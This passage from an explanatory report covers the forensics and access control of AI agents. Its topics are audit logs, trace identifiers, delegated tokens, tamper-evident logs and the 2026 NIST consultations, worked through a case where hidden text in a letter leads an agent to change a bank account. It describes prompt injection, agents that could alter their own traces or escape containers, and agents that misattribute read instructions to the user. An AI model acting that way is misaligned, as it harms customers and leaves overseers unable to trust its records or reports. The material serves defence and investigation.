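| Mesh access log | Time, method, path, response code, addresses | Caller's certificate identity | Anyone who controls the proxy or its settings |
| Policy decision log | Policy version, input, result | Labels for the rules that applied | Anyone who can edit its masking and drop rules |
| Gateway log | Tool name, tool server, trace identifier | Arguments and results | Gateway administrators |
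| Kubernetes audit log | Account, verb, object, response status | Content of the request | Cluster administrators |
| Agent software's trace | Agent, version, model, conversation | Prompts and messages | The agent's own program |

The mesh log is the least informative here. The default format in Istio's *Envoy Access Logs* includes neither the caller's certificate identity nor the request body. The investigator sees a successful POST to the gateway, but the agent sends every tool call to the same path, so reading the letter and changing the account look much the same. Administrators can add the identity to the format, as a user did in a 2020 forum thread, *Verifying mTLS between services*. According to Solo.io's guide *Access logs*, the connection-level proxy in Istio's ambient mode already records the identities at both ends, but logging for gateways and request-level proxies is off by default.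 With sidecars, the proxies at both ends log each request, so the gateway's proxy still has a record if an agent has tampered with its own sidecar.

The policy engine records more. An entry in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* contains the whole input to the decision, which in Podala Narasimha's design includes the agent, the user, the tool and its arguments. The investigator can tell that the policy allowed Maria's agent to change customer 4417's account, and which version of the policy was in force. The entry doesn't show whether the change succeeded. If a masking rule removed the account number, the entry lists the missing field. The engine discards entries that match a drop rule or exceed any rate limit an administrator has set.

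By default, the log described in agentgateway's *MCP observability* includes the tool's name but not its arguments or result, so it shows that a session called update_customer but not for which customer. The standard fields described in Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* also identify the tool the agent called.

The customer database's own log, if the company keeps one, is the best evidence that the record changed. It may attribute the change to the tool server's account and omit both Maria and the agent. Kubernetes' log wouldn't help with this incident, because it covers only requests to the cluster's API server. It could help if the agent had scaled a service, but Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the API server logs nothing until an administrator supplies an audit policy. At the "Metadata" level, the log omits the content of requests, so scaling a service to ten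 copies looks the same as scaling it to zero. *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* also warns that the client supplies some fields, including the name of its software and most of the listed source addresses. An attacker can falsify those, so the authenticated account is better evidence.

Only the agent software's trace records the whole session from the agent's side. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for such data, is still developing its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A trace that follows these conventions identifies the agent, the model and the conversation, and a company can choose to include the messages sent to the model. Those messages let the investigator find the hidden instruction and see that the agent read it before changing the account. But the agent's own program writes the trace, so planted text might lead an agent that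 can run shell commands to alter the trace or stop it. An agent with only a few narrow tools can't be made to rewrite it.

### Linking the records

The investigator now has to show that these entries describe the same event. Matching timestamps works on a quiet system, but not when hundreds of sessions are calling the same tools. The usual solution is a trace identifier, a random number that the first component creates and every later component copies into its records. Model Context Protocol has a standard place for it in each request's metadata. Searching for one identifier then returns the entries for the reading of the letter, the policy decision, the tool call and the database change, in order.

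The link breaks wherever a component doesn't pass on the identifier. The tracing software vendor Langfuse notes that Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers produce separate traces by default. MCP's *Server Context* explains that the official Ruby toolkit preserves the identifier but leaves developers to connect it to their tracing system. The gateway vendor Tyk describes a setup in which one tool call creates two log entries. Unless tracing is on, the second entry looks exactly like a direct request to the underlying service.

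Podala Narasimha wants a single trace to run from the first alert to the API server's audit event. Kubernetes' audit format has no dedicated field for a trace identifier, so someone would have to add the identifier as an annotation or match the audit event to the rest of the trace by time and account.

Companies also trace only some of their traffic. Google Cloud recommends tracing 1% or 0.1% of requests on busy production systems to control costs. At 1%, a single harmful request has a 99% chance of leaving no detailed trace, though the gateway's ordinary log entry remains. The gateway can also let the caller choose which requests to trace, so a company could have its agent software mark every change to a customer record for tracing.

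A trace identifier does not prove who acted, because the caller supplies it and a compromised program could send one copied from another session. To establish who acted, an investigator needs authenticated identities and a record of which identity delegated authority to which.

### Whose name is on the change

How much the database log reveals about responsibility depends on the credential that reaches the database.

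| Credential | Name in the database log | Who could have made the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | Maria and office-assistant | The agent, with authority from Maria |
| Maria's own token | Maria | Maria, or any program holding her token |
| Shared account | crm-service | Any person or program using the account |

If the agent used Maria's token, the log looks as if she entered the impostor's account number herself. Records from the gateway or the agent software might show that she didn't, but only if the company kept them and can link them to the change. If the agent used a shared account, the log doesn't name the wrong person, but the investigator may have to check everyone who uses that account.

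The delegated token produces the first row only if the tool server passes it on and the database records both names. Kubernetes can record both through a feature called impersonation. Its audit log has one field for the account that made the request and another for the user it acted for. The term has a different meaning in OAuth, where impersonation hides the agent.

Logs lose information more easily when delegation chains are longer. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to call a service. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request or how the add-on was chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests recording the calling agent, the receiving agent, the permissions used and the ID of the step that led to the call. *Authorization Architectures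 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving the state of the whole delegation chain at each call, since the final token may not contain it. When the chain crosses companies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records consistent.

Even a complete chain shows only that the agent was working under Maria's authority. She asked for a summary, and the chain does not show whether she also wanted the account changed.

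### The minimum evidence

In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI lists what a company should collect at a minimum:

- the person or system that started the work, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with as little sensitive content as possible
- the tool action and its destination
- any required approvals and the policy decisions
- the result of the action and what it changed
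- links to the company's existing security records.

In the guide, three kinds of records each explain part of an agent's action. Gateway records show what the agent attempted and with what authority. Records from the endpoint, the machine the agent runs on, help establish the state of the agent and its software at the time. Records from the agent software can often help explain the purpose of the action and which credentials the agent used. In Maria's case, endpoint records could help determine whether someone had broken into the agent's program or had only planted text for it to read, two problems that need different repairs.

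A missing field can make a question impossible to answer, however many entries the log has. Suppose a rule requires approval for every change of bank account, but the log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that such a rule is then undecidable from the record, meaning an investigator cannot show either that the agent complied or that it broke the rule. In their other example, an agent tries to send an email, is refused, rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent complied on its first attempt or found a way around the policy.

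### Making changes to the record visible

An attacker who takes over an agent has a reason to edit the logs. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can check.

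In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone replaces the account number in entry 500, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 501. To hide the edit, the attacker has to recalculate every later fingerprint. An attacker who controls the whole log can do that, or can delete the most recent entries, so the company should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach. A signature provides similar protection as long as the company keeps the signing key away from the agent and the log server.

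Checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in Nian and colleagues' tests, so delay is probably not the main obstacle to adoption. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed had any protection of this kind.

A signed entry is strong evidence that update_customer ran at a certain time with a certain account number, if the component that signed it was working properly. The entry would be identical whether Maria asked for the change, the agent misread an honest letter, or hidden text told the agent to make it. The signature also covers only what reached the log. If the agent had a direct route to the database, the gateway's log could be intact and have no entry for the change.

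### Finding out why the agent acted

Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their intent as well as their actions. Agent software can save the reasoning that a model writes before a tool call, but that text may not give the real cause of the call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) warns that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read but attribute it to the user's prompt. Maria's agent might write that she requested the new account number. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

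Investigators can compare an agent's stated reason for an action with the other evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw. It traces each action back through the session and classifies it as instructed by the user, inferred from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. The study cautions that even a complete set of inputs can't guarantee a single explanation, because the same model may respond differently to the same text.

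*AgentTracer* (2026) automates part of this search. It starts from a harmful event, such as a deleted file, and works back to the planted text and the tool call that retrieved it. It needs the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tool results, and assumes the attacker hasn't altered any of them. If a language model helps investigate, its conclusions also need checking, which *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) does by comparing them with the saved records.

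Rerunning the event is a better test of cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a matching version that lacks only the suspected cause. In Maria's case, this would mean giving the agent the letter with and without its hidden text. ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and rarely caused harm when the suspected cause was absent.

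At those rates, one harmless rerun proves little, so investigators have to repeat both versions many times. Even then, they learn only that the hidden text can cause the change, which doesn't prove that it did so that day. Most of the incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. The agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task, so an investigator who looks only for planted instructions will often find none.

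### The cost of keeping everything

All of these methods work better with full prompts and tool results, which are also among the most sensitive data a company could log. OpenTelemetry makes recording them optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal information. In Maria's case, the log would contain customers' letters and bank details, so it might be more useful to a thief than the database.

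Logs that save the model's full input at each step grow quickly because the software resends the whole session history with every call. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), the session contains 100,000 tokens of distinct text, but the logs store 2.55 million, about 25 times as much. A company can avoid most of this duplication by saving only the new text at each step.

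OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of each decision while minimizing private content. For example, the log could contain a letter's fingerprint and location, while the letter itself stays in the document store under its usual access rules. An investigator could later confirm that the letter hadn't changed, but would lose the evidence if someone had deleted it.

### Acting on a record in time

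A log limits harm only if a person or a program acts on it soon enough. If the agent changes the bank account on Monday and the refund goes out on Friday, an alert on Tuesday leaves time to stop the refund, while an equally accurate alert on Saturday can only help with the investigation.

Some of the delay comes from the logging system. When Kubernetes sends audit events to an outside service, it waits up to 30 seconds by default to fill a batch, and it drops events if its buffer fills up. An agent making 60 calls a minute could make 30 calls before the first event left the API server, and a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, could finish in that time.

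Kubernetes also has a strict mode in which a request fails if the server cannot log its arrival. This mode does not stop a harmful request that the server logs successfully.

Podala Narasimha proposes detecting problems with alerts that fire when an agent uses a new verb, enters a new namespace or makes calls at an unusual rate. He considers a burst of refused calls a strong sign of prompt injection. Maria's agent would trigger none of these, because it made one routine, permitted call. A rule that compares the change with her request for a summary might catch it, but such judgements are sometimes wrong.

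Few studies measure detection times for agents. Li and colleagues' half-second median comes from a monitor built to catch the attacks in the test. Nian and colleagues define a measure of the time between a violation and its discovery, but a system can meet their standard for auditability even if that time is long.

Somebody then has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions the company has approved beforehand, and leave serious or unclear cases to people. If a customer's bank account has been changed, the automatic response could hold refunds to the new account until someone has called the customer. That would work even if no alert identified the agent as hijacked.

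## What deployments, surveys and public consultations report

Companies no longer have to build controls like these themselves. Google Cloud offers a gateway for agents' tool calls and is previewing a judge model to go with it. Amazon has AgentCore, a service for running agents. SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights, discussed its partnership with AgentCore at a conference. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) summarizes the advice from the event: give every agent a human owner, grant access when needed instead of permanently, and enforce controls outside the agent. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on a running agent with optional monitoring in hardware.

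Announcements like these show that customers can turn on a feature, but not how many have done so or whether their agents now cause less harm. Finding out whether harm has fallen would require a comparison, such as incidents per thousand agents before and after companies install a gateway.

Large organizations may still lack basics such as a unified system for establishing an agent's identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no such system across its agencies.

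### Common shortcuts

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how people set up agents in practice. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and on conversations with the industry, and they warn against five habits:

- People give an agent their own login.
- Developers equip agents with API keys and tokens that last a long time, and often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.
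- Companies give agents broad roles instead of the access a task needs.
- Users run an agent on their own computer under their own account, so it can do whatever they can.
- Companies rely too heavily on people to approve requests.

Fisher and Galluzzo consider these the same problems that identity specialists have faced for decades. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds a newer risk by letting an agent ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. An agent could use this feature to request a password and then log in as the user. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

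The post describes credential sharing as common but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether 10% or 90% of companies do it. Measuring this would require a survey that asks a representative sample of companies which credentials their agents hold and who reviews the logs. The survey's funding would matter, because security vendors benefit from alarming answers.

Vendors' figures call for similar caution. Okta, which sells identity software, states that a typical application performs 50 operations a minute and an AI agent 5,000. At that rate, a stolen token valid for five minutes would allow 25,000 calls. But in Kodathala's tests a model took more than a second to respond, so an agent that waits for the model before each call would make fewer than 60 calls a minute. Reaching 5,000 would require many simultaneous sessions or many calls per model response.

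### Two US consultations

The US government asked for public comment on agent security twice in early 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued the first request, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in January. CAISI asked about threats, defences, ways to test them, and how to limit and monitor the places where agents run. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a digest of the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the request covered misaligned models as well as attacks.

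In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened a second, narrower consultation with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The center asked about least privilege for unpredictable agents, how zero-trust principles could apply to an agent's permissions, and whether an agent's identity should stay fixed or change with each task. It also asked who may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, such as a payroll table and a staff directory.

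The paper limits the project to agents inside an organization, where the organization has more control over them and the systems they use. The project would leave agents from untrusted outsiders to a later phase. Possible test cases are agents that help with office work, analyze security data, or write and deploy software. One of the standards under consideration, Next Generation Access Control, lets an event change the policy. That could support something like Silverlock's ratchet, in which an agent loses permissions after it reads protected data.

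The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Wallsten and Lam count more than 80 substantive comments in the CAISI consultation. Respondents to both consultations chose to take part, and many sell AI models, cloud services or security software, so the responses are better evidence of what the industry wants than of what most companies do.

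### What respondents agreed on

In May, CAISI published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that worry about these threats holds back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

In Wallsten and Lam's reading, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view, as did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group.

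Respondents most often named prompt injection as the top threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, argued for at least one deterministic check outside the model. A deterministic check, such as a Rego or Cedar rule, always gives the same answer to the same request. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

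CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security software, so they have an incentive to recommend more of it. The same argument carries more weight when AI developers make it, because they are conceding that customers can't rely on their models to refuse. But the developers also benefit, because the argument makes customers responsible for part of the defence.

Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. For example, PocketOS's agent used a valid token to delete a database. A company that counts only break-ins might never record such an accident.

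Several respondents wanted human approval to depend on how much is at stake. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described a $1 million renewal that went ahead without a checkpoint. Others, including the software company Splunk, warned that standards for logging and monitoring agents are underdeveloped.

A group at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, well above what agents achieve today. If those figures apply to each action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and once every 100 days at 99.999%.

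### Where respondents split

Many respondents wanted agents to have their own identities, with limited permissions that an operator can revoke quickly, but they disagreed about the design. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, proposed a naming service for agents based on web domains. SpruceID, which builds digital credentials, wrote *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). In a post about those comments, it favours policies in the form of signed documents that any system can verify, instead of permissions set separately on each resource. An agent that needs more access would send a request to a person or another authorized agent. Okta writes that "the answer isn't another control layer" but identity management rebuilt for autonomous software.

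Wallsten and Lam point out that a lot of money depends on which design NIST adopts. Every other company would have to build for that design, and the firm that proposed it would gain a lasting advantage. Calling the standard voluntary may change little, because courts could use it to decide whether a company was negligent, and insurers and government buyers could require it. Wallsten and Lam don't think one firm can dictate the outcome yet, because the respondents work on so many different parts of the technology.

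Respondents also disagreed about how strict the guidance should be. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) called the field "still nascent" and agents hard to evaluate, and gave both as reasons for rigorous guidance. ACT, a trade association for app developers, worried that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind would shut out small firms.

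Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let an agent escape its container, and the gateway's rules would not apply to what it did next.

The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends a standard system of credentials for access to the most capable agents, so that only users with the expertise and internal controls to handle powerful hacking abilities can get them. Each AI company now runs its own access program with its own criteria. A standard system would keep some dangerous agents away from attackers, but it would not limit what an approved company's agent does inside that company's network.

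### The state of the NIST project

By December 2026, the concept paper had led to several publications but no announced demonstration. The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites further comments on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". NIST's August post began a series, which Booth (2026) continued on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In a talk two weeks later, Galluzzo still described the laboratory demonstration as planned.

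On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed as relevant to agents. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They could help prevent forged logins like Storm-0558's, but not the misuse of a hijacked agent's own valid token.

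Standards groups were still debating basic questions about agent identity. After a November IETF meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people the agents act for.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI guides

Two companies that sell agents have published advice on how to contain them. Anthropic's framework, from May 2026, has three tiers (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) matched to how mature a company's security is and how much risk it accepts. Its eight-phase plan covers identity, access, sandboxing, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and protection for its memory. Anthropic calls zero trust "a proven foundation" but wants permissions limited to each task. It also warns that attackers may succeed through persistence instead of by exploiting a flaw.

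OpenAI's August guide recommends stronger controls as an agent's potential impact grows. Its emphasis differs from that of Anthropic's tiers, which could matter to a small company whose agent can move money. The company's security team might fit Anthropic's first tier, while the damage the agent could do calls for much stricter controls.

OpenAI also wants each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In its main example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The repository's policies block both changes. The agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge one, and limits on outbound traffic help contain anything it tries to send out. The agent may still waste time or propose harmful code, but nothing reaches production without another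 decision.

The guide states that "no single control layer can determine that an action is safe". Sandboxes limit what an agent's code can reach, payment systems enforce spending limits, and people settle ambiguous cases. OpenAI expects authorization to keep working whether an agent is mistaken or misaligned, which few of the other proposals state so directly. It also advises companies to review a tool again whenever an update adds a new action, and to rehearse their incident response before giving agents broad autonomy.

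Both companies profit if customers feel safe enough to deploy more agents. Under OpenAI's guide, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for the outcome, even when OpenAI or another provider runs the platform and is responsible for its security. The guide contains no data on whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

### Is existing zero trust enough?

In its August post, NIST comes closest to arguing that existing zero trust is enough if companies apply it properly. It treats today's identity standards as the foundation for agents and attributes many current problems to known bad practices. NIST has nothing to sell. Amazon and Microsoft also want to build on existing frameworks, but they sell cloud and identity services that already fit those frameworks. The accidents at Replit and PocketOS support NIST's view, since separate databases or a token with narrower permissions could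 have prevented them.

But even according to the post, an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for flaws or find forgotten credentials, and the standards have to evolve. The best objection is that "properly applied" requires listing the access an agent needs, which nobody can do in advance for open-ended work.

A larger group wants zero trust to cover individual actions and tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend permissions for each task, and Google's Beyond Zero would decide separately whether to allow each action. The password manager company 1Password argues that authorization has to adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes, and SailPoint's chief executive, Mark McClain, also calls for real-time decisions. All of these companies sell agents or the products that would control them, but benchmarks suggest that task permissions stop many attacks without greatly reducing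 the work agents complete when the user describes the task clearly.

Someone still has to define the task, and if a language model does it, the company again depends on a model's judgement. Small companies may also be unable to afford a decision service that every action has to pass through.

Others accept that access control is necessary but argue that it cannot be used to judge an agent's behaviour. Anthropic, which sells its own security product, writes that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". A reader who replied to NIST's post wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." OpenAI's renewal of an unwanted subscription and the bank account change in Maria's case both fit this description.

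However, a control can limit harm without judging behaviour. A purchase-order rule and a delay on deletions both work whatever the agent's reasons, whereas the language models used to judge behaviour make mistakes. Access control still doesn't block a harmful action that looks exactly like a permitted one, but a company can reduce this risk by permitting less or making more actions reversible.
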